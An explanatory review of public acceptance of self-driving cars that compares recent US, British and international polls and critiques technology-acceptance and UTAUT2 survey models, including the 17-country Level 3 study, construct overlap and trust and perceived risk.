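# Public acceptance of self-driving cars: what drives it and how the push-pull and technology-acceptance models explain it

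## What it means to accept a self-driving car, and how many people do

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for all or part of a trip. Public acceptance covers what people think of these cars, whether they want them on the roads, and whether they would ride in one. Researchers in psychology and transport have studied it since the early 2010s, mostly with questionnaires, because even a car that crashes less often than a human driver can't save lives if people won't ride in it or allow it on their streets.

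Researchers rely on two families of models to explain the answers. Technology-acceptance models, which began with office software in the 1980s, explain a person's intention to use a technology by their perceptions of it, chiefly how useful and how hard to use it seems. Push-pull models, which marketing researchers borrowed from the study of migration, also include what people dislike about the option they would be leaving, which for self-driving cars is mostly human driving, both their own and other people's.

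### Level 3 cars and robotaxis

Engineers grade driving automation on a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, the software can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must constantly watch the road. Cars are usually called self-driving from Level 3 up. *How different autonomous vehicle presentation influences its acceptance* (Hryniewicz and Grzegorczyk, 2020) lists the top three levels as conditional automation (Level 3), high automation (Level 4) and full automation (Level 5). A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, while a licensed driver stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no standby driver while it stays within its limits, such as the boundaries of a particular city. A robotaxi is a Level 4 taxi that passengers hail by app, with nobody at the wheel.

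Someone can reasonably want to buy a Level 3 car but refuse to ride in a robotaxi, or the reverse. The buyer of a Level 3 car spends a lot of money, but keeps the steering wheel and must be ready to take over when prompted. A robotaxi passenger pays only a fare and gives up all control during the ride, but can go back to ordinary taxis the next day. Many surveys ask only about "self-driving cars", so respondents may have either in mind.

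Robotaxis are an ordinary commercial service in some places and absent in most. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began opening its cars to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought it to 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In China, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in 2022. Britain had no commercial service as of July 2026, though Uber, Lyft and the British company Wayve were seeking permission to carry passengers in London (London Assembly, 2026, *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs*). People polled in San Francisco are therefore judging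 cars that drive on their streets, while people polled in Leeds have probably seen them only on a screen.

### Four outcomes under one word

Hryniewicz and Grzegorczyk separate citizen acceptance, the general public's response to a technology, from consumer acceptance, the intention to buy and use it. Both can be divided further. A citizen may think well of self-driving cars and still not want them on local streets, and a consumer who intends to ride in one may never do so. The four resulting outcomes are judging the cars favourably, supporting them on the roads, intending to use them, and using them. Endorsement, a favourable judgement with no commitment to ride, is the easiest of the four.

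Pollsters rarely measure all four at once. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) is an exception. It is a web poll of 1,112 US adult citizens, conducted between 1 and 5 May, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The same people answered every question, so the shares cannot differ because of differences between samples.

| Outcome | What YouGov asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable judgement | "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" | 7% chose a driverless car over a car with an average driver |
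| Support on the roads | Whether they would "support or oppose allowing driverless taxis" in their city or town | 31% support |
| Intention to use | "Would you personally want to ride in a driverless car", given the opportunity | 32% definitely or probably would |
| Actual use | The same question, with the answer "I already have" | 4% |

One could accurately report from this single poll that 4% of Americans accept self-driving cars, or that 32% do. Far more people would ride in one than the 7% who rate it safer than a human driver. Another 12% saw no difference in safety. Even if everyone in those two groups wanted a ride, at least 13% of the sample would want one while believing that the human driver is safer or being unsure. Curiosity probably explains some of that, and some people may think that a less safe car is still safe enough.

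Judgements of safety also depend on the time frame in the question. When YouGov asked which would be safer in 50 years, 30% picked the driverless car and 34% the average driver. Support and intention to use are almost equal, at 31% and 32%, but they may not come from the same people. Someone may be glad to try a robotaxi on holiday but object to a fleet of them at home. Opinion and intention can also move in opposite directions. In YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of Waymo declined during the year while the number who would consider using it rose.

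Surveys of people's intention to use self-driving cars get very different results depending on whether they ask about trying one, owning one or choosing one over a human driver. The Marist Poll asked 1,542 American adults in July 2025 how likely they would be to try a self-driving taxi, and 45% said they were likely or very likely to. When Gallup asked about owning or leasing a driverless car in October 2025, the figure was 19%, perhaps because a lease is a much longer commitment than a single ride. YouGov asked 1,002 US adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, and 78% chose the human driver. In Britain, 85% of the 1,000 adults YouGov asked in October 2025 made the same choice. Some of the people who would try a robotaxi must therefore prefer a taxi with a human driver, so the 45% overstates demand for a robotaxi service.

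Polls differ even on how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found that 10% of Americans had, while YouGov found 4% seven months later, when more cities had the cars. One possible reason is that some respondents count a trip in a friend's car with Level 2 assistance.

### What the newest polls found

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), one of the larger recent American polls, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. Pew asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, whether or not they had been in one. Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable and 16% somewhat comfortable, while 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable. Discomfort was common across age groups, incomes and regions, but 40% of those who had already ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable.

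Annual surveys of US drivers by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, show that fear of self-driving cars has fallen since 2023 but was still higher in early 2025 than in 2022. The share who said they would be afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then slipped to 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that it was 61% in January 2025, when AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers. The share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% between 2024 and 2025, as Puma notes in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* on a regional AAA club's site.

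Later polls point weakly in the same direction. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* polls, a quarter of Americans said in September 2025 that they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 29% said so in May 2026. Polling error alone could explain the rise. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, similarly described a poll for Scripps News on 1 October as showing some warming, with many people still not ready to give up control of the car. Expectations have clearly risen. Gallup found that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, 12 points more than in 2018, while willingness to own or use one had not changed.

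British opinion is less favourable. On 29 January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether Britain should allow cars with no human driver on board onto its roads, and 20% said yes while 62% said no. In a follow-up question, 23% said they would be willing to ride in one if the law allowed it, and 68% said they would be unwilling (YouGov, 2026). In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November, Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. They feared job losses most, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*.

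Londoners are slightly more accepting, or the question they were asked made them seem so. In the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), for which YouGov surveyed 1,053 residents between 12 and 19 June, 29% supported the use of robotaxis in the city and 42% opposed it, while 29% said they were likely to use one. The question explained what a robotaxi is, asked for a view "in principle" and offered a neutral answer, any of which could have reduced opposition. When asked to choose up to three worries, 48% chose the car's response to unexpected situations, 41% road danger and 39% technical failure. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, also from November, reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but that Londoners tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers, which matches the American finding.

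Acceptance can stay low even where robotaxis already operate. Los Angeles County has had them for several years, and the USC Schaeffer Center (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents there between 20 February and 10 May. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year, while 28% had used Uber or Lyft with a driver. Nine percent rated driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any mode of transport in the survey. In San Francisco, where Waymo also operates, a San Francisco Chronicle poll found largely positive opinion, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

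National averages are a poor guide to how individuals feel about self-driving cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) pooled answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" On a scale from 0 to 10, 57% answered between 0 and 3, the range classed as uncomfortable. People in the Philippines were the most concerned, and people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable. The surveys ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some of the differences between countries may reflect when people were surveyed. Country of residence accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes on this question and two others about AI. The rest was between people in the same country, which is the variation the survey models try to explain.

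### How to read a survey model

The models use the same few statistical terms. For example, a hypothetical survey might ask people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with statements about robotaxis.

A *construct* is an attitude that researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from several survey answers. For example, they might ask whether a robotaxi would save the respondent time, free them to work and make getting around easier, then average or otherwise combine the three answers into a score for "perceived usefulness". Using several questions reduces the effect of any one question's wording, which can be large, as the polls show.

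A *standardized coefficient*, written β, is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor when the other predictors stay fixed. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If β is 0.40 between usefulness and intention to ride, then of two people who match on everything else in the model, the one who scores one standard deviation higher on usefulness will on average score 0.40 standard deviations higher on intention. Using standard deviations makes it possible to compare predictors measured on different scales.

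*Variance explained*, or R², is the share of the differences between respondents that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the outcome)

With only one predictor, R² is β squared, so a β of 0.40 explains 16% of the variance in intention. Models with several predictors do better. Hryniewicz and Grzegorczyk cite an estimate that existing models explained about half the variance in acceptance of self-driving cars on average. That is a good result for a questionnaire about attitudes, though it leaves about half the variation between people unexplained.

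A *structural equation model* is a set of linked regressions among constructs, which researchers draw as boxes and arrows and estimate together. Hryniewicz and Grzegorczyk built one in an experiment with 303 people, who saw advertisements presenting a self-driving car as either caring and safe or efficient and capable. The arrows ran from two starting attitudes, fear of such cars and the wish to reach one's own goals with one, to perceived ease of use, perceived usefulness and intention. Both attitudes were much more closely associated with acceptance of the caring car than of the efficient one.

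When arrows form a chain, the first variable has an *indirect effect* on the last, which is the part of their association that runs through the variable in between. If trust predicts usefulness with a β of 0.50, and usefulness predicts intention with a β of 0.40, the indirect effect of trust on intention is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If trust also has a direct arrow to intention, with a β of 0.10, the total effect is 0.30, so looking only at the direct arrow would greatly understate how strongly trust is associated with intention.

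The word "effect" implies causation, which a questionnaire alone can't establish. Researchers choose the direction of each causal link before they fit the model, and when all the answers are collected at once, a model with a link reversed will often fit the data about as well. For example, someone who has already decided to ride may persuade themselves that the car is useful.

### Toward the machine, or away from the driver

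When the USC survey asked Los Angeles residents about harassment and crime, 21% of women rated driverless services as safe or very safe, while only 13% gave Uber or Lyft with a driver that rating. The most likely explanation is that a driverless car has no stranger at the wheel. Concern about human drivers may also have contributed to the poor crash rating, since the survey did not establish whether residents distrust Waymo's technology or how other drivers will react to it.

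A researcher using a technology-acceptance model would count that feeling of security as part of the car's usefulness. A researcher using a push-pull model would treat unease about human drivers as a separate force, one that could make people want a change before they knew anything about the replacement. Both models can fit the same answers but differ on whether a better car or a worse experience of human drivers would change them. The answers alone may therefore not show whether people who accept a self-driving car are attracted to the car or want to get away from human drivers.

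## How technology-acceptance models explain the intention to use

Researchers who apply technology-acceptance models to self-driving cars mostly use four: the technology acceptance model (TAM), the theory of planned behaviour, UTAUT and UTAUT2. The same construct often appears in several of them under different names.

### Four models and what each one added

Fred Davis, an information-systems researcher, published TAM in 1989 to explain why office workers took up some computer systems and avoided others. Perceived usefulness, in TAM, is how far a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they expect it to take no effort. Ease of use counts twice, because people may prefer an easy system for its own sake and may also get more done with it. With every variable in standard deviations, two regression equations express the model:

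usefulness = a × ease of use + error

intention = b × usefulness + c × ease of use + error

The letters are standardized coefficients. The direct effect of ease of use on intention is c, and its total effect is c + a × b.

Early versions of TAM also put attitude, a general liking or disliking of the idea of using the system, between these perceptions and intention. In 1996, Davis and Viswanath Venkatesh argued that the model explained just as much without it. *A new framework to predict and visualize technology acceptance* (2024), a study of shared self-driving cars, reports that researchers who study cars still disagree, with some leaving attitude out and others treating it as the immediate cause of intention. Huang (2023), in *Psychological factors affecting potential users’ intention to use autonomous vehicles*, kept it and added trust, enjoyment and perceived value. Among 232 respondents,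 usefulness, attitude, trust and enjoyment were each directly associated with intention, while ease of use predicted usefulness and attitude.

The theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, covers any deliberate action, such as voting or giving up smoking. Its three constructs are attitude, subjective norm (what people who matter to you would want you to do) and perceived behavioural control (whether you think you have the means and ability to do it). TAM has no equivalent of the last two. A person may think a robotaxi is useful and still not take one because their family would disapprove or because they doubt they could work the app.

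Yuen, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles Using the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, tested the theory on 526 Seoul residents recruited at five subway stations in April 2019. The questionnaire defined self-driving cars as Level 4 and above. For attitude, respondents rated buying such a car from "foolish" to "wise" on a seven-point scale. For subjective norm, they said whether people important to them would want them to use one, and for control, whether they had the resources, time and opportunities. Attitude had the largest standardized coefficient on acceptance (0.61), followed by control (0.52) and subjective norm (0.43). The model explained 74% of the variance in acceptance.

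Yuen and colleagues also examined what might influence attitude and control. The largest influence was relative advantage, meaning how much better than an ordinary car respondents expected a self-driving one to be. Its total effect on acceptance was 0.45, all of it through attitude and control. That figure needs caution, because the paper's coefficients imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between relative advantage and acceptance, but its correlation table gives 0.07.

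In 2003, Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged eight earlier models, including TAM and the theory of planned behaviour, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). Its four constructs are roughly usefulness, ease of use, other people's views and practical support, and the strength of each can vary with age, gender and experience. UTAUT modelled technology use at work, where an employer often chooses and pays for the system. In 2012, Venkatesh and others adapted it to consumers, who choose and pay for technology themselves. This version, UTAUT2, adds enjoyment, value for money and habit.

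The table shows which names correspond across the models. The statements are slightly shortened from a questionnaire on Level 3 cars described in *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance* (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2020).

| Construct | Name in the older models | Name in UTAUT and UTAUT2 | Statement to agree or disagree with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Perceived usefulness (TAM) | Performance expectancy | A Level 3 car would be useful in my daily life |
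| Ease of use | Perceived ease of use (TAM) | Effort expectancy | It would be easy to use |
| Social influence | Subjective norm (planned behaviour) | Social influence | People who are important to me think I should use one |
| Practical support | Perceived behavioural control (planned behaviour) | Facilitating conditions | I could get help from others if I had difficulties |
| Enjoyment | None | Hedonic motivation (UTAUT2 only) | Using one would be fun |
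| Value for money | None | Price value (UTAUT2 only) | Not asked |
| Habit | None | Habit (UTAUT2 only) | Not asked |

Nordhoff and colleagues left out the last two because Level 3 cars were not yet on sale, so nobody could have a habit of using one. None of the four models includes trust or perceived risk, though many researchers who study cars add them.

### The 17-country study of Level 3 cars

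*Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) is the broadest test of UTAUT2 on self-driving cars, with answers from 18,603 licensed drivers. L3Pilot, an EU-funded project on Level 3 cars, collected the answers between April 2019 and March 2020, more than six years before the analysis appeared in July 2026. It surveyed between 1,003 and 1,216 people in each of 17 countries on five continents.

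Market research firms recruited respondents from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and income, and paid most of them about a euro. They screened out people who almost never drove and people who answered "I don't know" to every question about what a Level 3 car can do. The sample therefore leaves out non-drivers, who may have the most to gain from a robotaxi.

Respondents first read a short description of a Level 3 car, which mentioned that the car may prompt the driver to take over at any time. They then rated statements like those in the table from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

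Saravanos used partial least squares, a form of structural equation modelling that combines the answers for each construct into a weighted score and estimates the regressions among the scores. The outcome, intention, combined five statements: intending to use a Level 3 car in future, expecting to use one if it were available, using it for everyday trips, using it in bad weather or darkness, and planning to buy one. Some of these require much more commitment than others. In the European part of the survey, 60% agreed that they would use a Level 3 car if they had access to one, but only 28% planned to buy one.

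| Construct | Direct effect on intention, 17 countries | Total effect on intention, 17 countries | Direct effect in the 2020 European analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.107 |
| Social influence | 0.331 | 0.825 | 0.393 |
| Enjoyment | 0.185 | 0.352 | 0.496 |
| Ease of use | 0.054 | 0.097 | 0.082 (not significant) |
| Practical support | 0.028 | 0.277 | −0.095 (not significant) |
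| Variance in intention explained | 82.7% | | 87.7% |

Ease of use adds very little once the other constructs are in the model, even though it is one of Davis's two original constructs. *A Review of Technology Acceptance Model Application in User Acceptance* (Ho, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 TAM studies of self-driving cars and found that ease of use appeared in them more often than any other construct.

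Personal characteristics mattered even less. The coefficients for age, gender and experience with driver-assistance features such as lane keeping were all between 0.02 and 0.03 in size, with older people and women slightly less keen. They were statistically significant only because the sample was so large. Gender and experience did not change how strongly any construct predicted intention, and age changed it only slightly. Young and old people may still differ in how keen they are, because the age coefficient measures only what age adds after the model has accounted for usefulness, enjoyment and the other constructs, which may themselves differ with age.

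Nordhoff and colleagues had already fitted almost the same model to 9,118 drivers in eight European countries, but found a different ranking of the predictors of intention to use. Enjoyment was the strongest, followed by social influence, with usefulness a distant third. Saravanos suggests that usefulness may matter more across a broader range of countries. However, the two analyses are not independent, because those eight countries are among the 17 and supply about half of the larger sample.

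Another likely reason is that the two analyses measured usefulness differently. Saravanos kept 23 of the 24 statements in the questionnaire. Nordhoff and colleagues kept only 12, two for each construct, and dropped the rest because they fitted their own construct too loosely or correlated too strongly with other constructs. Their two usefulness statements were that a Level 3 car would get the respondent to their destination more safely and that it would do so more comfortably. They dropped both statements that contained the word "useful". As they point out, comfort is close to enjoyment, so their enjoyment score may have absorbed some of the effect of usefulness. The two analyses also used different estimation methods.

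The two analyses rank the constructs differently, but both find a similar direct effect for social influence (0.331 and 0.393) and little direct effect for ease of use or practical support. The role of ease of use is less clear in a smaller survey of 358 Americans. *Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (Saravanos, Pissadaki and colleagues, 2024) found that all five constructs helped to determine acceptance, though 84% of respondents had a bachelor's or master's degree.

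### Where the total effects come from

Social influence has a direct effect of 0.331 in the 17-country study but a total effect of 0.825, by far the largest. The difference comes from the arrows that Saravanos drew among the predictors. Enjoyment has fewer of these, so it is an easier place to start. In the model, people who expect to enjoy the car also find it more useful and easier to use, and people who find it easier to use find it more useful. Enjoyment therefore reaches intention by four routes:

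- directly: 0.185
- through usefulness: 0.389 × 0.382 ≈ 0.149
- through ease of use: 0.194 × 0.054 ≈ 0.010
- through ease of use and then usefulness: 0.194 × 0.112 × 0.382 ≈ 0.008

These add up to about 0.352, nearly twice the direct effect.

Social influence has arrows to all four of the other predictors. To find its total effect, one multiplies each of those coefficients by the total effect of the construct at the other end:

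0.331 + (0.653 × 0.277) + (0.519 × 0.352) + (0.307 × 0.382) + (0.127 × 0.097) ≈ 0.82

The terms in brackets are, in order, the effects that pass through practical support, enjoyment, usefulness and ease of use, and together they make up about 60% of the total. Saravanos concludes that social influence is the strongest overall driver of intention, and recommends persuading people through trusted acquaintances, visible early adopters and demonstrations.

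That conclusion depends on the order in which the model places the constructs. The model has arrows from social influence to every other construct and none back, so any correlation between social influence and the others counts as an effect of social influence. Its total effect is therefore almost the same as its correlation with intention. The published coefficients imply correlations with intention of about 0.85 for usefulness and about 0.81 for enjoyment. If Saravanos had placed usefulness first, with arrows to everything else, usefulness would have had the largest total effect, at about 0.85, and the model would have fitted the same drivers' answers about as well.

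UTAUT2 did not originally include effects of its predictors on one another. Nordhoff and colleagues added ten, as Saravanos and colleagues explain in the American study, mostly because earlier studies had found the constructs to be positively related. But a positive relation doesn't show which construct influences the other. Someone may come to like the idea of a Level 3 car because their friends do, or may already like it and assume that their friends would agree.

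The questionnaire makes the second explanation quite plausible. Respondents rated statements such as "people whose opinions I value would prefer that I use" a Level 3 car. Few people can have discussed this with their friends in 2019, and between 37% and 39% of the European respondents chose the neutral answer to the three such statements. Many of the others were probably guessing, most likely based on their own opinion. If so, campaigns that rely on friends and early adopters might do much less than a total effect of 0.825 suggests.

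In the 2020 paper, Nordhoff modelled enjoyment as a cause of usefulness, but later work reversed the direction. In *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2026) studied more than 9,000 drivers in nine countries and modelled usefulness as a cause of enjoyment, on the psychological theory that thought comes before emotion. They found the positive effect they expected, as the 2020 paper had in the other direction. If enjoyment were the last step before intention in the 17-country model, its total effect on intention would fall from 0.352 to its direct effect of 0.185.

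*A new framework to predict and visualize technology acceptance* similarly criticizes research on self-driving cars in general. Saravanos accepts that a one-time survey cannot establish causes, and calls for studies that follow people over time. An experiment could test the causal order more directly. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that most people like them approve of Level 3 cars, then check whether that half rated the cars as more useful and enjoyable.

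### What it means to explain 83% of the variance

The model explained 82.7% of the differences in intention, which is high for a survey of attitudes, and the European analysis explained even more. But a model can explain this much without having found five separate causes if its predictors and outcome measure nearly the same thing.

Saravanos checked for this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between statements about different constructs with correlations between statements about the same construct. Suppose the usefulness statements correlate with one another at 0.70 on average, as do the intention statements, and a usefulness statement correlates with an intention statement at 0.35. The ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5, so the two constructs are clearly different. If usefulness and intention statements also correlated with each other at 0.70, the ratio would be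 1, and the answers would not distinguish usefulness from intention. Researchers commonly treat 0.90 as the upper limit.

Five of the 15 pairs of constructs in the 17-country study were above it:

| Pair | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|
| Usefulness and intention | 0.966 |
| Social influence and intention | 0.950 |
| Ease of use and practical support | 0.938 |
| Enjoyment and intention | 0.924 |
| Usefulness and enjoyment | 0.924 |

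This list includes all three strong predictors and the outcome they are supposed to explain. Usefulness alone, with a correlation of about 0.85 with intention, would account for about 73% of the variance in intention. The other four constructs, together with age, gender and experience, add only about ten percentage points.

Saravanos replies that the constructs remain statistically distinct. The ratio for usefulness and intention has a 95% confidence interval of 0.962 to 0.971, which excludes 1, and every statement correlates most strongly with its own construct. This shows that the constructs are not identical, but with more than 18,000 respondents, the intervals are so narrow that even a ratio of 0.99 would probably pass the test. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the difference is large enough to matter. Saravanos also concedes that respondents may have been expressing one broad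 liking for the cars rather than separate judgments, and therefore advises caution about small differences between the coefficients for usefulness, social influence and enjoyment.

Some of the overlap comes from how researchers sorted the statements. One of the four social influence statements in the 17-country study is "I would recommend a conditionally automated car to others", which expresses the respondent's own opinion rather than other people's. It correlates almost as strongly with intention (0.768) as with social influence (0.826), the narrowest gap of any statement. Nordhoff and colleagues dropped it from the European analysis. In the Seoul survey, Yuen and colleagues used a nearly identical statement about recommending the cars to family and peers, but counted it as part of acceptance, the outcome. A model that uses the same opinion as both predictor and outcome will naturally predict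 well.

Saravanos also tested the model's predictions by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the respondents, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the answers of those left out. For the five intention statements, the model's squared errors were 38% to 55% smaller than those from guessing the average answer every time. The model predicted better than the average on all 19 statements in the test.

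A tougher benchmark was ordinary linear regression, which predicts each answer directly from other answers, without constructs or arrows. The model did not beat it on any of the 19 statements. The model's average error was 0.676, compared with 0.649 for the regression and 1.148 for guessing the average. The gap of about 4% is small, and a regression with few restrictions is hard to beat when it is fitted to thousands of respondents. Still, if the constructs and arrows described how people really decide, one might expect them to improve prediction at least a little. Saravanos concludes that the model has strong explanatory value but no proven advantage in prediction over a simpler one.

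### One opinion or five?

If the constructs overlap this much, respondents may have been expressing a single opinion of Level 3 cars in all their answers. De Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, tested this on the same 17-country data by applying principal component analysis to the answers to 41 statements about Level 3 cars. This method looks for the smallest number of underlying scores that can reproduce the answers. One score, which they call the general acceptance factor, accounted for 55% of the variance in all 41 statements, and no other accounted for more than 4%.

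The statements most closely tied to the general factor were about intending to use the car, finding it useful in daily life, expecting to enjoy it and being willing to recommend it. These supposedly measure four different constructs, but all correlated with the factor at 0.83. De Winter and Nordhoff could also divide the full set of statements into six sensible groups, but the groups' scores correlated with one another at between 0.54 and 0.82.

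Correlations this strong make the coefficients unreliable, as de Winter and Nordhoff demonstrated with age. Older respondents scored lower on three of the groups of statements, with correlations of −0.19, −0.12 and −0.21. When all three groups went into one regression to predict age, their coefficients were −0.07, 0.09 and −0.23. The first and third groups had almost the same correlation with age but very different coefficients, and the second group's sign changed. A regression has to divide up what its predictors share, and small changes in the data or the choice of statements can change that division. This may be why usefulness and enjoyment swapped places between the European and the 17-country analyses.

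There are at least two explanations for the general factor other than a real overall opinion. One is common method bias. When a person answers every question in one sitting and on the same scale, anything that affects their answers in general, such as a good mood or a habit of agreeing, makes those answers correlate. De Winter and Nordhoff looked for this by comparing fast and slow respondents. The general factor explained 60.0% of the variance among those who finished in under 10 minutes and 48.6% among those who took more than 20 minutes. Answering style therefore seems to be responsible for some of the overlap, but the factor still explained about half the variance among slow respondents. Slow respondents aren't necessarily careful, though, as some may have left the survey open while they did something else.

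Four statements that de Winter and Nordhoff left out also point to answering style. These were about worries, such as whether a malfunction might cause an accident, so agreeing with them meant accepting the car less. If respondents had a single opinion and answered consistently, those who liked the car should have disagreed with the worries, but these statements correlated only weakly with the rest. Some people may have ticked "agree" to everything, or people may like the idea of the car and also worry about it. Either way, leaving these statements out made the general factor look somewhat larger.

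The other explanation is similar wording. De Winter and Nordhoff point out that "easy to use" and "useful in my daily life" may look like much the same statement to someone who has never seen a Level 3 car. The items for practical support and ease of use are even more alike. One practical-support item is "I could acquire the necessary knowledge to use" the car, and one ease-of-use item is that "learning how to use" it would be easy. In the European analysis, the coefficient between these two constructs was 0.845. Nordhoff and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who believe they have the necessary resources find the car easier to use, but respondents may have read the two sets of items as the same question.

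Pooling 17 countries could add to the problem. If people in some countries agree more readily with any survey statement, the constructs will correlate across the pooled sample even if they are unrelated within each country. Saravanos did not fit the model separately for each country or test whether the statements meant the same thing in every language.

The constructs are more distinct in other studies. De Winter and Nordhoff cite a 2021 meta-analysis of hundreds of UTAUT studies, which found correlations of 0.28 to 0.60 between the constructs, well below those in the Level 3 survey. Most of those studies concerned technology that people could already use, and de Winter and Nordhoff expect the general factor to shrink once people have tried a real Level 3 car. A 2017 study of driverless public transport, in which most respondents had ridden in the vehicle, gives this some support, with correlations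 of 0.33 to 0.69. The size of the general factor also depends on the questionnaire. In a 2018 survey of 7,755 people with 58 statements about driverless vehicles, the first factor explained only 19.6% of the variance, though it was still far larger than any other.

De Winter and Nordhoff suggest that whether the factor is real may not matter much in practice, since someone who readily ticks "agree" may also readily accept new technology. That is possible, but it seems less convincing if the aim is to predict who will use a car, because ticking a box is free while a Level 3 car is expensive.

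### What makes a car "useful"?

Even if usefulness were clearly separate from intention, it might not explain much. In 2007, the information-systems researchers Izak Benbasat and Henri Barki complained that studies had repeatedly confirmed the importance of usefulness, but few had asked what makes a system useful. Managers need to know that to decide what to change in their software. The same year, Richard Bagozzi, who had worked with Davis on the early model, argued that TAM was too simple and did little to explain why people find a system useful or how they get from intention to action.

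This complaint applies fairly strongly to cars. Nordhoff and colleagues found the UTAUT2 constructs "very generic", which left respondents to attach their own meanings to them. Their example is ease of use. Of the European respondents, 71% agreed that a Level 3 car would be easy to use, but none of the ease-of-use statements mentioned the hard part, which is taking over when the car asks, perhaps in the middle of a film. Some laboratory studies have found that people take over less well when they have been reading or watching a video. Respondents had read about the request to take over, but when they rated ease of use they may have been thinking of switching the system on.

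Defenders of TAM have two good answers. First, its generality is deliberate. Short, general scales work for a spreadsheet, a phone or a car, so researchers can compare results across technologies and build on one another's work. Second, later versions do explain what makes people find a technology useful. TAM2, which Venkatesh and Davis published in 2000, includes factors such as whether the system is relevant to the person's job, how good its results are and whether other people approve. TAM3 followed in 2008 and did the same for ease of use.

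Researchers have tried this for cars too, with mixed results. Yuen and colleagues traced attitude back to relative advantage, which meant saving time, reaching places more easily and being kinder to the environment. Their model combined these into one score, so it cannot show which advantage mattered. The 17-country study measured usefulness with two general statements, one about safety and one about comfort. All four had correlations of 0.86 to 0.88 with the usefulness score, which implies correlations of roughly 0.7 with one another. People who thought the car useful tended to think it safe and comfortable as well, and the model combined all these answers into one score, so it can't show which of these a manufacturer should improve.

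Saravanos removed one usefulness statement, about doing other things while the car drives, because it correlated too weakly with the others (0.655, below the usual minimum of 0.70). Removing such statements is standard and makes the scale more consistent, but this one was the most specific to the technology, since free time is the main thing a Level 3 car offers that a Level 2 car does not. People also disagreed about it. In the European sample, 42% said they would use the time for other activities, 31% said they would not and 27% were neutral.

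None of these scales measures how bad people find the alternative. The closest item is a statement in the Seoul survey that self-driving cars "would solve problems that I have encountered with conventional cars", which Yuen and colleagues counted as an advantage of the new car. Someone who is tired of dangerous drivers and someone who simply loves gadgets could therefore get the same score for relative advantage.

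## Trust and perceived risk

Davis designed TAM for office software, which rarely injures its users. A worker who doubts a new program can try it for an afternoon and go back to the old one if it makes mistakes. Someone who doubts a self-driving car can't test it as safely, because the mistake they worry about is a crash. They may believe that a robotaxi would be useful and easy to use and still refuse to get in. To account for such people, researchers who study self-driving cars often add trust and perceived risk to the model.

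### What the two constructs mean

Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025), in *A simple model for complex technology*, define trust as the belief that self-driving vehicles will behave benevolently, competently and predictably in traffic. A competent car does its job reliably, and a predictable one behaves in ways that make sense to the people around it. Benevolence is mostly about the developers, for example whether they put passengers' safety first.

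*Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) defines perceived risk as a person's own estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This estimate may be far from the real risk. In principle, perceived risk also differs from a lack of trust, since a person can trust a car's software and still worry about icy roads or the truck behind. In questionnaires, however, the two can be closely related. *The central role of trust and perceived risk* (Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.725 between them in a survey of 938 Hungarians about fully automated cars. One trust statement in the survey was that driverless cars can provide "a robust and safe mode of transport", and one risk statement expressed worry that malfunctions "may cause accidents". Someone who agrees with the first will probably disagree with the second.

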